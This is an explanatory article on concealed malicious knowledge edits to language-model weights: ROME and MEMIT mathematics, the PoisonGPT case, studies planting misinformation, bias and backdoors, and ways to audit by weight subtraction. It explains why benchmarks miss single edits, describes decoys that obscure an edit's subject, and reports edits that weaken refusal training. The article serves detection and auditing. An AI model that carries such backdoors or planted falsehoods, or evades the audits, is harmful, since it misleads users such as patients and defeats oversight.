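# Concealed malicious knowledge edits in language models: how tampered weights escape interpretation, and how to audit them

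## How a knowledge edit changes a model's weights

A knowledge edit is a small, deliberate change to the weights of a language model that replaces one stored fact or response with another and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour almost untouched. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model continues a text. Researchers developed editing to correct models without retraining them. For example, if a model's output still gives Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany, an edit can update that fact. The same operation can also insert a falsehood. Anyone can download an open model, edit it and publish the result under a plausible name, as a security company did in 2023 with PoisonGPT, an altered copy of a public model. People who download such a copy have no obvious way to tell whether somebody has tampered with it.

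An auditor searching for an edit needs to know how edits change the weights. In locate-then-edit methods, the most popular family, the change has a known algebraic form that can be derived with basic linear algebra. That form determines most of what an auditor can do and most of what an editor can do to hinder the auditor.

### Facts as keys and values

Researchers who edit models' knowledge treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "the Eiffel Tower", "is located in" and "Paris". An edit changes only the object, so that the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome". The triple has a direction, so Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. An auditor who tests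 only the second statement can therefore miss an edit to the first.

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass one vector per token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. The layer adds both outputs to the token's vector. The MLP contains two weight matrices. The first, together with a simple nonlinear function, turns the token's vector into a longer vector of activations. The second, called the projection matrix, brings that vector back to its original length.

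Meng and colleagues treat the projection matrix W as a store of key–value pairs. The long activation vector going in is the key k, and the short vector coming out, Wk, is the value. When the key represents the Eiffel Tower, the value encodes properties of the Eiffel Tower that later layers can use to produce "Paris". All the pairs share the same weights, so W can at best approximate the right value for every key. Changing W to edit one pair therefore disturbs the others, and editing methods differ mainly in how they limit this disturbance.

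The evidence for this comes from an experiment the same researchers call causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 factual prompts that it completes correctly, and added noise to the tokens of the subject until the average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored internal states from the undisturbed run one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Restoring a state in the fifteenth layer, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points. MLP modules near that position had a much larger effect than attention (6.6 points against 1.6). When the researchers later edited the model at every combination of layer and token, the edits worked best in roughly the same place.

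"Windows Media Player" was an exception, because the decisive token was the first, "Windows", rather than the last. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If they are right, an auditor who suspects a particular falsehood still doesn't know which layer to inspect.

### Singular value decomposition

The auditor's main tool is a standard way of taking a matrix apart. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix M as a sum of very simple pieces,

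M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

in which each piece is a column vector u times a row vector vᵀ, both of length one, times a strength σ. The strengths are the singular values, and the sum runs from the strongest piece to the weakest. A single piece can do only one thing to an input: it measures how far the input lies along v and returns that amount of u, scaled by σ. The number of pieces with a strength above zero is the rank of the matrix, so a matrix that consists of one piece has rank one.

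An audit examines the weight difference, which is the suspect model's weights minus the reference weights (a trusted copy from before any suspected change), matrix by matrix. A trained weight matrix normally has a rank of about the length of its shorter side. After an edit of one fact by the method below, the difference in the edited matrix has rank one, meaning that it is the product of one column and one row. In GPT-2 XL, whose projection matrices have 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, an edit may alter all ten million entries of a matrix, yet a column of 1,600 numbers and a row of 6,400 determine every change. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an editor writes a batch of facts in one step, the rank of the difference generally equals the number of facts. Because published weights are rounded, the remaining singular values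 will be tiny instead of zero, so the auditor looks for a sharp drop in the singular values.

### The ROME update

Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) on their tracing results, and it remains the simplest case. It edits one fact in one projection matrix. First it computes the key k by running the model on several short texts that end in the subject's name and averaging the activations at the last token. Next it searches for a target value v\*, a vector that would make the model complete the prompt with the new object if the MLP produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that an edit relocating the Eiffel Tower to Rome doesn't stop the model from calling it a tower. Only then does ROME change the weights. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues,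 2025) describes the procedure as fine-tuning in two steps, in which gradient descent finds the target and a formula then changes the matrix to produce it.

The formula uses r = v\* − Wk, the shift in output needed to send the subject's key k to the target v\*. The change ΔW must satisfy ΔW k = r. Infinitely many matrices do, and ROME uses the one that changes the outputs for ordinary keys least.

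Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already stores, let V hold their values, and let C = KKᵀ. The matrix C records how heavily ordinary keys use each direction. Nobody has the true K, so ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text. Suppose that W is the best least-squares store for the existing pairs, which means that WC = VKᵀ. The edited matrix Ŵ = W + ΔW should again minimise the squared error ‖ŴK − V‖², now under the condition Ŵk = v\*. The method of Lagrange multipliers handles a condition of this kind by adding one term with an unknown vector Λ:

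ŴC = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W leaves ΔW C = Λkᵀ, and multiplying by the inverse of C gives ΔW = ΛkᵀC⁻¹. The requirement ΔW k = r then settles Λ, because kᵀC⁻¹k is just a number: Λ = r / (kᵀC⁻¹k). Hence

ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The assumption about W is an idealisation, since pretraining does not solve this least-squares problem. The result doesn't really depend on it, although C must be invertible. For any initial W, the same ΔW also minimises ‖ΔW K‖², the total squared change in the outputs for existing keys.

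Two by two matrices are enough to see it work. Take k = (1, 1), let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let the required shift be r = (2, 0). The inverse of C has 0.25 and 1 on its diagonal, so kᵀC⁻¹ = (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25. Dividing gives the row (0.2, 0.8). Multiplying the column r by that row gives the change:

- first row of ΔW: (0.4, 1.6)
- second row of ΔW: (0, 0)

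Applied to k, the first row yields 0.4 + 1.6 = 2 and the second yields 0, which is r.

The key has equal components in both directions, but four fifths of the shift goes through the second column. Ordinary keys use the first direction four times as heavily, so weighting by C puts most of the update in the second. A simpler change with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) would also send k to r, but it would disturb the existing store more. Weighted by C, its disturbance is 4 × 1² + 1 × 1² = 5, against 4 × 0.4² + 1 × 1.6² = 3.2 for ROME. However, ROME moves an ordinary key that lies only along the second direction by 1.6, where the simpler change would move it by 1.

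If the same subject is given a different new object, one that needs r = (0, 3), the rows of the change become (0, 0) and (0.6, 2.4). The numbers have moved to the other row, but their proportion is still one to four. The column part of a ROME edit depends on what the editor wants the model to produce, but the direction of the row part depends only on the subject's key and on C. An auditor with the reference weights can therefore often recover the subject.

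### Many facts, several layers

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once. It stacks the keys of all the edited facts into a matrix Kₑ and their required shifts into a matrix R, and computes ΔW = R Kₑᵀ(C + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME imposes the new fact as an equality, while MEMIT relaxes the equality to a least-squares goal that covers new and old facts together. For the toy edit, this formula gives a first row of (0.22, 0.89), which shifts the output for k by 1.11 instead of the requested 2. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, the third to the eighth in GPT-J (a model with 6 billion weights). It edits them from lowest to highest, gives each a share of the remaining shift, and recomputes the keys after every step because a change in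 one layer alters the input to the next. An auditor who compares such a model with its reference weights should find several changed matrices in neighbouring layers, each with a low-rank difference and none containing the whole edit.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) confines the change to directions that preserved knowledge does not use. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀, finds the directions in which those keys have no component, and multiplies the change by a matrix P that removes everything outside these directions. Then ΔW P K₀ = 0, so the edited matrix returns exactly the old value for every preserved key. In a real model, hardly any direction is completely unused. AlphaEdit therefore counts a direction as free if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ, which measures how heavily the keys use it, is no more than 0.01, and this makes the guarantee approximate.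 In the toy example, the two directions have usages of 4 and 1, so neither would qualify and AlphaEdit could make no change. If the second usage were 0.001, the whole change would be in the second column. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) adds that the protection extends only to the sample of facts used to compute P.

### How researchers score an edit

Suppose someone edits a model to say that Michael Jordan plays baseball. Efficacy measures whether the model now prefers "baseball" to "basketball" after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Generalization measures whether it does so when the prompt is reworded, as in "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" Specificity measures how often the model still prefers the right answer for subjects that the edit should not affect, such as Kobe Bryant or Magic Johnson.

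The usual test set is CounterFact, which contains 21,919 statements, each with a false new object to which the original model assigns a low probability. Its scores compare only the probabilities of the new object and the old one. A second set, zsRE, counts an edit as successful only if the right answer is the model's top choice, but it measures specificity on a random unrelated fact. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues judge that this specificity test hardly detects damage, because an edit most often spills over to neighbouring subjects. A high specificity score in one paper may therefore come from a test that would have missed the damage found in another.

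All the scores below are percentages on CounterFact.

| Method and model | Facts edited | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Specificity before editing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | one at a time | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 83.0 | Meng and colleagues (ROME paper) |
| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 83.5 | Meng and colleagues (MEMIT paper) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 83.5 | Meng and colleagues (MEMIT paper) |
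| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 89.5 | Fang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 89.5 | Suresh and Hariharan |

The rows near 50% probably reflect broken models rather than edits that half worked, because a model that had lost all information about the subject would rank the new object above the old one about half the time on every one of these tests. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the published AlphaEdit scores at 2,000 edits (99.3% efficacy on Llama 3 8B) and found the collapse at 5,000 in all four models that they edited that many times. Oddly, GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, and they leave open whether that recovery is real. AlphaEdit worked very well in Qwen2.5-3B but barely worked in Phi-3 and Gemma-2, two newer models. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Phi-3 and Gemma-2 arrange or rescale their MLP computations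 in ways that the method does not account for.

Thousands of edits may thus degrade a model's behaviour enough to reveal the tampering, but a single edit is very unlikely to. High efficacy and generalization mean that the planted claim turns up however the user words the question, and high specificity means that spot checks on other subjects find nothing wrong. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue persuasively that the three qualities by which researchers judge a good editing method are the same ones a malicious editor would want. Even the single ROME edit does lower the specificity score on neighbouring subjects by about four points, so it has some effect on nearby facts, but an auditor would have to be asking about those subjects already to notice it.

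### Edits, fine-tuning and adapters

Most altered models on public platforms were changed by fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new text, or by training an adapter, rather than by knowledge editing. LoRA, a common type of adapter, is a small low-rank set of weights trained on top of a frozen model. Youssef and colleagues compare what each technique needs to change one fact. Full fine-tuning takes thousands of examples and modifies 100% of the weights. LoRA takes hundreds and adds about 1% new weights without modifying the original ones. ROME and MEMIT each take a single example, and modify at most 1% and 3.4% of the weights respectively. Neither adds parameters or slows the model down, so file size and speed can't be used to detect an edit. MEMIT takes just under three minutes to edit ten facts in a 7-billion-weight Llama model.

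Based on these figures, an edit should be easy to tell from fine-tuning, because it changes only one projection matrix or a handful in adjacent layers, while fine-tuning changes matrices throughout the model. Adapters make this somewhat harder. Publishers often merge an adapter into the model before release by adding its low-rank product to the original matrices, so a benign adapter can also leave a low-rank weight difference. Low rank alone is therefore weak evidence of an edit. The number and kind of matrices changed are better evidence, since locate-then-edit methods target MLP projection matrices in the middle layers, while an adapter can be attached elsewhere.

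### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor may want to answer three separate questions: whether the model was changed, where it was changed, and which subject, relation and object the change involves.

An auditor who has the reference weights can subtract them from the model's weights. Any difference beyond rounding shows that the weights were changed, and the matrices that differ show where. Subtraction doesn't directly show what the edit says, because the difference contains the vectors r and kᵀC⁻¹ rather than words. To read the edit, the auditor has to connect those vectors with names and statements, usually by computing keys for a list of candidate subjects and looking for a match. This method can't identify a subject that isn't on the list.

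Concealment mostly works by obscuring that connection. For example, Sun and colleagues propose mixing decoy subjects into an update so that the recovered keys point to the wrong names. They intend this to protect privacy when an edit removes someone's personal data. The decoys mislead anyone who tries to read the update, but they don't remove it. If the architecture and code stay the same, different behaviour requires different weights, so no disguise can reduce the difference to zero. Concealment may therefore make the third question unanswerable while the first two remain answerable.

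Without reference weights, an auditor can answer the first two questions only statistically, but they remain separate from the third. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed up to fifteen of the strongest singular components from a matrix and counted how many distinct continuations the model produced for each unrelated Wikipedia text. GPT-J averaged 1.37 with ordinary weights and 2.46 with ROME-edited weights. On Llama 3 the gap was narrower, 1.36 against 1.84. The comparison suggests that somebody has edited the matrix but doesn't identify the edited fact. They also treat reversing an edit, which means recovering the original answer, as a separate task that an auditor can attempt without first reading the edited fact from the weights.

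Other traces depend on how many edits are made and how they are made. Gupta and colleagues found that after thousands of edits to Llama 3 8B, the overall size (the norm) of the edited matrices had grown to more than ten times its original value under MEMIT and twice its original value under AlphaEdit. A single edit can't be expected to increase the norm that much. The researchers also measured how confidently models recall facts. Unedited GPT-2 XL assigns an average probability of 0.39 to facts it can recall, and after AlphaEdit it assigned 0.98 to the edited facts. High confidence is an unreliable sign of editing, however, because the figure fell to 0.39 when they stopped the search for the target value earlier.

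A change in a model's weights is weak evidence of tampering, because every fine-tuned model differs from its reference weights and nearly all of those differences are benign. If a copy is presented as identical to the original and isn't, the auditor can discard it and use the reference weights without learning what the change was for. The harder case is a copy that people want because it differs, such as a model tuned for medicine or Portuguese. Changes to most of its matrices are consistent with what the publisher advertised, so the auditor could distinguish a planted fact from the advertised improvement only by examining the content of the change.

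## What malicious edits have done, and the tests they passed

### PoisonGPT

The best-known malicious edit came from Mithril Security, a company that sells AI security tools, in July 2023. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe using ROME to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model answered Yuri Gagarin, the Soviet cosmonaut who was the first human in space but never went to the moon. They then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models, under the account name "EleuterAI", which omits the "h" in the real name. Their hypothetical victim was a school that downloads the copy to build a history tutor.

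People downloaded the copy more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it for breaking its rules on deceptive content, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). The download page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it didn't mention the planted falsehood. Huynh, Mithril Security's chief executive, told Vice he was "pretty sure" that the people who downloaded it knew about the edit and wanted to study it. If he was right, PoisonGPT probably deceived nobody, and it is poor evidence that a misspelt name tricks people. The edited model stayed available because Mithril Security also listed it on Hugging Face under the company's own name.

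Huynh and Hardouin's only evidence that the edit would escape a safety check is that the original and edited models' accuracies differed by 0.1 percentage points on ToxiGen, a set of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups. They conclude that a platform that screened uploads with benchmarks would have let the edited model through. That is very likely true, but ToxiGen can't show it, because it doesn't test facts about the moon. They report no tests on history, general knowledge or other questions about space flight, so their claim that the model works accurately on every other prompt goes well beyond what they measured.

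Huynh and Hardouin also had a commercial motive, since their post invites readers to join the waiting list for AICert, a tool meant to prove which data and code produced a model. A Hugging Face spokeswoman told Vice that this framing served as an advertisement, but agreed that provenance matters and that current ways of examining a model can miss important behaviour. A year later, Millet's *AICert v1.0* presented the finished tool as the company's answer to PoisonGPT. The commercial motive doesn't make the edit less real, but it may explain why Huynh and Hardouin treat such an edit as nearly undetectable and don't discuss comparing the copy's weights with those of the public original. Subtracting one set of weights from the other should have revealed a single altered matrix.

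### Side effects near the edited fact

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) measured how cleanly ROME edits GPT-J, the model behind PoisonGPT. They suspected that the usual specificity test was too easy because its questions about neighbouring subjects never mention the edited subject, so they put a sentence stating the edited fact in front of each question. For example, after an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the prompt about Montesquieu's native language begins with the false claim about Darrieux. The table gives the percentage of questions on which GPT-J still ranked the right answer above the planted one.

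| GPT-J after | Usual test | With the edited fact mentioned first |
|---|---|---|
| no edit | 83 | 63 |
| fine-tuning of one layer | 79 | 54 |
| MEMIT, one fact | 82 | 40 |
| ROME, one fact | 79 | 33 |

The unedited model also loses 20 points, since the extra sentence pushes any model towards the wrong word, but the model edited with ROME loses 46. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call the effect "loud facts". They edited GPT-2 medium, a much smaller model, to place the Louvre in Rome. Once a prompt had mentioned the Louvre, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (2023) reports that ROME also changed facts about related entities about 21% of the time. That figure comes from a comparison with the researchers' own editing method, for which they report no such failures.

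These results suggest that PoisonGPT could also have answered other questions wrongly in a conversation about the first moon landing. This helps an auditor a little, because a prompt that mentions the subject may reveal the tampering without asking about the edited relation. But the auditor still has to think of the subject, which in PoisonGPT was a description ("first man who landed on the moon") rather than a name. Because edits work in one direction, PoisonGPT might well have answered questions about Neil Armstrong correctly.

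### Misinformation and bias

PoisonGPT was one edit of one model. In the first broad study, *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) planted false statements in five models, each with seven or eight billion weights. Some statements were commonsense misinformation, such as "Vaccines contain microchips". Others, which the researchers call long-tail, used specialist terms from medicine, physics, chemistry, biology or geology, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination".

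They scored each edit on a standard question, a reworded one, and one that used another name for the subject ("immunizations" instead of "vaccines"). They call the last score portability. The table lists the three scores in that order, each as the percentage of answers that matched the planted claim after a ROME edit. Before editing, no model gave the planted answer more than 12% of the time.

| Model | Commonsense: standard / reworded / other name | Long-tail: standard / reworded / other name |
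|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90 / 70 / 72 | 52 / 47 / 29 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85 / 40 / 55 | 83 / 43 / 17 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 73 / 54 / 53 | 58 / 49 / 13 |
| Alpaca 7B | 45 / 32 / 23 | 53 / 38 / 6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 75 / 47 / 49 | 80 / 61 / 13 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that commonsense misinformation is easier to plant, but on the standard question, obscure claims did slightly better in Alpaca and Vicuna. The clear difference is in the last figure of each group, because planted obscure claims rarely held up when the name was changed. The results are also well below the near-perfect efficacy reported in the papers that introduced these editing methods. One likely reason is that the original papers compare the probabilities of two words, while Chen and colleagues check whether the model's response has the planted meaning.

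They also tested fine-tuning a single layer, which gave mixed results, and in-context editing, which was often the most effective method. In-context editing puts the false statement into the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so inspecting the weights can't reveal it. It is a greater threat to people who use a model through someone else's service than to people who download one.

To inject bias, Chen and colleagues planted sentences such as "Poor performer in math is female" and then asked questions whose only fair answer is that the text doesn't say. A ROME edit raised the share of stereotyped answers on Llama 3 from 44% to 92% for gender and from 14.8% to 100% for race. Planting a single biased sentence about gender in Llama 3 also raised the share of biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation, on average over five such sentences. Chen and colleagues present this spread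 as evidence of how much harm one edit can do. It also makes a biased edit easier to notice, because a platform that already runs a fairness benchmark could see the score change without guessing the planted sentence.

### Edited facts in reasoning

A false fact does more damage if a model also uses it to work out other things. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether models do this. The benchmark combines several existing datasets covering misinformation, bias and unsafe behaviour, and includes 3,000 false facts that affect the answers to questions needing two or more steps. For PoisonGPT, a two-step question might be which country the first person on the moon came from. A model that had fully absorbed the edit would answer the Soviet Union.

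Most edits changed the models' answers to direct questions about the planted fact but had little effect when the fact was one of several steps needed to reach an answer. On Llama 3 8B, ROME raised the rate at which the model gave the planted answer to a direct question from 22% to 99%. In the multi-step test, the model recalled every planted fact, but the share of final answers that followed from the false fact rose only from 15.6% to 21.0%. Results on Mistral and Qwen were similar.

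This inconsistency could help an auditor who already suspects a particular claim. If the model answers "Gagarin" directly but still gives answers pointing to the United States when a question depends on that fact, it is contradicting itself. Ordinary models also make mistakes on multi-step questions, so one contradiction is only weak evidence of an edit. Plausible claims also carried over to multi-step answers more often than absurd ones. When the planted facts were real changes in the world, 45.6% of the multi-step answers on Llama 3 followed the edit. A false claim that looks like a recent news update may therefore be more consistent with the model's other answers, and harder to notice, than an invented one.

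Mao and colleagues describe malicious editing as largely preserving general capabilities, but their edits also often changed answers to questions they should not have affected, which is less reassuring for an attacker. The output stayed the same for only 42% of these questions with ROME on Llama 3, and for 37% with MEMIT. The questions probably concern matters fairly close to the edited subject, which would explain why broad benchmarks barely moved.

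They also tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that stronger models can be just as vulnerable. All the methods in that comparison work through the prompt, so the results don't show how vulnerable larger models are to weight edits. Neither this benchmark nor the 2024 study tested such edits on larger models.

### False medical facts

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, used rank-one edits to plant 1,025 incorrect biomedical statements, changing about 1.1% of a model's weights. They describe how an edited model could double the stated maximum dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol), risking liver damage, or present aspirin as safe for all children despite the risk of Reye's syndrome. These harms are hypothetical, since no patient or doctor used the edited models.

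The edited models repeated the planted statements when prompts were reworded and when generating free text. After GPT-J was edited to say that nitroprusside treats high blood sugar (it lowers blood pressure), the model repeated the claim in several contexts where nobody had asked for it directly. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, did not change. It is a weak test for the same reason as ToxiGen, since hardly any of the words it averages over depend on what nitroprusside does.

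Han and colleagues also ran a test much closer to the edited facts. They wrote 1,048 false statements, each linked to a question from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and compared Llama 3 8B's answers with and without these edits. The answers differed on 36% of the questions. This is a fairly modest success for an attacker, because nearly two thirds of the answers stayed the same even though each false statement was written for a particular question. A different answer also isn't necessarily wrong, since the original model made mistakes too. For an auditor, the 36% difference means that an examination in the right subject can reveal edits when there are about a thousand of them and each one matches a question.

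### Backdoors, weakened safety training and groups of agents

The same technique can change behaviour as well as facts. In their review of malicious uses, Youssef and colleagues describe two projects, BadEdit and MEGen, that used editing to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In their example, a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, and the model approves any application that contains the trigger words. An auditor who tests such a model only on applications without those words will see normal decisions.

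Editing can also weaken a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Youssef and colleagues cite experiments in which editing a single unethical response into a model made it respond unethically more often on other topics too. Han and colleagues report that an edit to one layer raised the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests against Llama 3 from 2% to 58%. This damage is comparatively easy to detect because it affects many prompts and public tests of refusal already exist.

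Youssef and colleagues describe another experiment, in which falsehoods spread from edited models to unedited ones in a simulated community of agents, more often as the conversation went on. The falsehoods persisted when the agents later consulted their saved conversations. Auditing the unedited models would have found nothing, because their weights were normal throughout. The edited agents had also received extra training to make them persuasive, so it is hard to attribute the spread to editing alone.

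### Why general benchmarks miss one changed fact

Chen and colleagues measured how a single edit affects a model's accuracy on four common benchmarks: BoolQ and NaturalQuestions for general knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics, and NLI for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The accuracies below are for Llama 3 8B, averaged over five edits.

| Llama 3 8B | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
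|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.40 | 35.81 | 99.60 | 85.00 |
| ROME, misinformation | 61.12 | 35.24 | 99.56 | 84.96 |
| ROME, bias | 61.96 | 35.88 | 99.56 | 85.36 |
| ROME, correcting an error | 59.92 | 35.88 | 99.44 | 84.80 |

The largest fall, 2.5 points on BoolQ, came from edits that corrected mistakes, so these scores can't separate malicious edits from helpful ones. The GSM8K score is oddly high for a model of this size, which raises some doubt about how that test was run. In 2026, Mao and colleagues reported similarly flat scores, but their figures for biased edits match those of Chen and colleagues to the last digit, including the standard deviations, and are presumably reused. Only their figures for misinformation and unsafe behaviour should count as new evidence.

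A short calculation shows why the scores hardly move. Suppose an auditor draws n questions at random from everything that users might ask, and the edit changes the answers to a fraction p of them. The chance that the test includes at least one affected question is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody knows p for a real edit, so the table uses a few assumed values to show how the formula behaves for a test of 1,000 questions. The last column gives an upper bound on the expected fall in the score, because it assumes that the original model would have answered every affected question correctly.

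| Share of questions the edit affects | Chance that the test includes one | Expected fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.001 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.01 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 0.1 points |
| 1 in 100 | more than 99.9% | 1 point |

If the edit affects one question in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 questions for a 95% chance of including an affected one. Even then, the score would not reveal the edit. A model that gets 62% of 1,000 random questions right has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so its score on another 1,000 would typically differ by about that much. With 300,000 questions the standard error shrinks to 0.09 points, which is still about ninety times the 0.001-point drop expected from the edit. A longer test is more likely to include the changed fact, but each wrong answer lowers the score by less.

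The side effects that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues measured change this only slightly. Suppose spillover makes an edit affect a hundred times as many questions, one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000. The test will probably include an affected question, but the expected fall in the score is still only 0.1 percentage points.

Real benchmarks are not random samples, so they may be more or less likely to cover an edited fact than a random sample would be. A trivia test might well include a question about who first walked on the moon, but it is much less likely to include one about osteoblasts, and a test of hateful language will include neither. If an auditor can run the original model, comparing the two models' answers question by question is better than comparing their scores, because a single switch from Armstrong to Gagarin stands out if the question is in the set. If the publisher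 has also fine-tuned the model, many answers will differ for reasons unrelated to tampering, and the comparison becomes much less useful.

Other behavioural tests look for the edit rather than a drop in quality. Mao and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to recognise edited facts from a model's outputs and internal activity, but found that it didn't work well on unfamiliar editing methods.

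### The objection that edits damage models

Some researchers doubt that editing is a practical method of attack, because it can ruin the model. Youssef and colleagues take this objection seriously, citing experiments in which certain single ROME edits left a model unable to predict ordinary text, and others in which a long series of edits made the model forget the earlier ones and finally become unusable. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point, that simple techniques for planting backdoors often damage a model so badly that nobody would deploy it. The damaged models were, for instance, much easier to persuade to ignore their safety training.

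Youssef and colleagues reply that later work fixed much of this. Revised versions of ROME avoid the known cases of collapse, and one of them also makes edits generalise better and disturb other facts less. AlphaEdit's good scores after 2,000 edits also support their reply, although it collapsed at 5,000.

The objection has a weakness even if editing methods don't improve. Published averages include failed edits, but a malicious editor who plants one fact can test the result and discard any copy that has collapsed. The tampered models an auditor encounters should therefore be in better condition than the average edited model in a research paper. When only a single fact may have been changed, the absence of visible damage is almost no evidence that the model is clean.

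### Malicious edits outside research

As of October 2026, there is no publicly known case of a malicious fact edit in a shared model outside research and demonstrations. The closest thing to an official record is ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It lists PoisonGPT among its case studies from 2023. PromptRiskDB, an independent copy of the catalogue, classes the case as an exercise by researchers on its page *PoisonGPT*. In a second case, described on PromptRiskDB's page *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a researcher showed that false facts could be edited into Llama 2 7B. The harm to the company in that case is hypothetical. PromptRiskDB rates the maturity of model poisoning in general as "demonstrated".

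The lack of known cases is probably decent evidence against large, clumsy campaigns, but it is weak evidence against a few quiet edits, which could easily go unnoticed. A user who sees a false answer will usually blame the ordinary unreliability of language models, and few people compare downloaded weights with the originals. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they expected people had potentially already used knowledge editing to harm open models, but they gave no example.

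Impersonation, the other half of the PoisonGPT scenario, has happened in practice. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Within weeks a copy appeared on Hugging Face under the account "Open-OSS", with a description copied almost word for word from the original. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy reached first place on the platform's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

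HiddenLayer, a security company, thinks those numbers are almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the copy, 657 had names that fit one of two automatic patterns. The number of real victims is therefore unknown. The incident shows that a stranger can imitate a famous developer and rise to the top of the list, and that download counts and likes are not evidence that a repository is trustworthy. The same loader program also appeared in six repositories under another account, one of them named after DeepSeek's V4 Pro model.

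The fake Privacy Filter told users to run a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. It did not contain edited facts. HiddenLayer could identify the attack because the repository contained malicious code that fetched more malicious code from a known address. An edited model needs no extra program and contacts no server, so it would pass a malware scan. The only trace of the edit in the download is in the values of the model's weights.

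### Who is exposed

Youssef and colleagues divide the people at risk into four groups. They rate companies that create models and specialists who fine-tune them as having low vulnerability, because both have the skill to choose and check their sources. People who run open models directly, such as journalists with confidential material, have medium vulnerability. The highest rating goes to people who never chose a model but read text or use software that somebody else produced with one. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Youssef and colleagues also rate the likelihood of an attack as high for all four groups, which looks overstated given that nobody has yet documented one.

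Malicious edits can be a threat even though most people use commercial services such as ChatGPT or Claude, whose developers control the weights. Youssef and colleagues note that newsrooms and organisations with strict privacy needs often prefer models they can run themselves, and that an employee with access to the weights could edit a commercial model too. Hospitals are probably the clearest example of organisations that need this privacy. Han and colleagues expect them to build on open models because patient data can't leave the hospital. They also describe a routine in which groups download a model, fine-tune it and upload it again for others to use, and someone could add an edit before each upload.

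Malicious edits add risks beyond the falsehoods and biased text that language models already produce without tampering. The objection that they add nothing new is partly right, since anyone who relies on a model for a drug dose should check it whether or not they suspect an edit. But Youssef and colleagues point out that many methods for finding bias and misinformation look for systematic patterns, and one edited fact needn't produce a pattern. An edit also lets somebody choose the error, so it can consistently favour one drug manufacturer in a way that random mistakes don't. Every hospital that downloads the model will get the same wrong answer.

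## Comparing a suspect model with the original weights

An auditor is in the strongest position with the original weights, which were publicly available for PoisonGPT. Subtracting them from the suspect model's weights, matrix by matrix, shows which matrices changed and the rank of each change. This doesn't require guessing the edit's content, which is harder to determine.

### Subtracting the weights

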